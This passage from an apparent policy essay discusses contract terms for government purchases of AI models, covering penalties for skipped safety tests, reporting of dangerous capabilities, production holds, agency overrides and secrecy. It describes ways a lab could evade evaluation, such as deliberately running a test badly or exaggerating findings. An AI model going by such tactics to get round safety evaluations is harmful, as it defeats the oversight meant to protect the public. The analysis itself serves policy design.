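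Requiring the test can reverse this. A skipped test is much easier to detect than a hidden result, because an evaluator can ask for the record. If evaluators have a 90 percent chance of detecting a skipped test, a penalty of about $7 million makes running the test cheaper than skipping it, provided the test costs little. A lab could still run the test badly on purpose, and only someone who understood the test and could watch it would be likely to notice. The contract therefore needs evaluators with technical skill as well as access to the files.

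A lab worried about the daily penalty might report everything, as some defence contractors seem to have done when disclosure became compulsory. AI models could give a lab far more trivia to report, as the 9.2 million flagged transcripts suggest. The contract should require one report on each kind of failure, with an estimate of how often it happens, rather than a report on every instance. The lab would face no penalty for concealing something that was never on the list, so it would have less reason to report it just in case.

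Manufactured findings are harder to rule out. A lab that bears a quarter of the loss from a hold would not normally want one. But a lab whose model was already going to be late could report an alarming capability and have the government pay for the delay. To limit this, the recipient should repeat the test before paying and count only losses from delay past a release date that the lab had set before the finding. The lab might also enjoy the publicity of having a model too dangerous to sell, which keeping the report confidential at first would reduce. The government could still pay for an unnecessary delay if a lab exaggerated a finding and experts disagreed about what the test showed.

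### When the customer wants speed or secrecy

A hold may annoy the agency that bought the model more than anyone else, because its staff have deadlines. A lab that expects this reaction will hesitate to report. Having an independent recipient for reports helps, but it cannot stop an agency head from deciding that the work is worth the risk. The contract should let the agency head override a hold only in writing and with reasons. If that happened, the lab would keep its credit for reporting and its protection from blame.

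Secrecy is a more serious problem. A source with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property. A recipient with secure systems and a duty of confidentiality can deal with most trade secrets, but it can do less about the government's own secrets. An intelligence agency that learned of a model's ability to break into foreign networks might not want anyone to fix the weaknesses the model exploited.

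The contract could require the recipient to tell at least one civilian agency with a duty to defend such systems, and to record who decided to withhold the report from anyone else. It should also state that the lab remains free to report to state authorities, because a federal contract overrides California's law where the two strictly conflict. These clauses would make it harder for one office to keep the finding to itself, though they would not force a determined government to share what it knew.

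A lab could also refuse to sign. A company with $50 billion in revenue doesn't need the business of most individual agencies, and it is unlikely to risk $93 million for a $20 million contract. The payments make the terms easier to accept because they allow a much smaller penalty. Agencies could also buy under one shared contract, which would be worth more to the lab than any separate order and would put a larger fee at risk.
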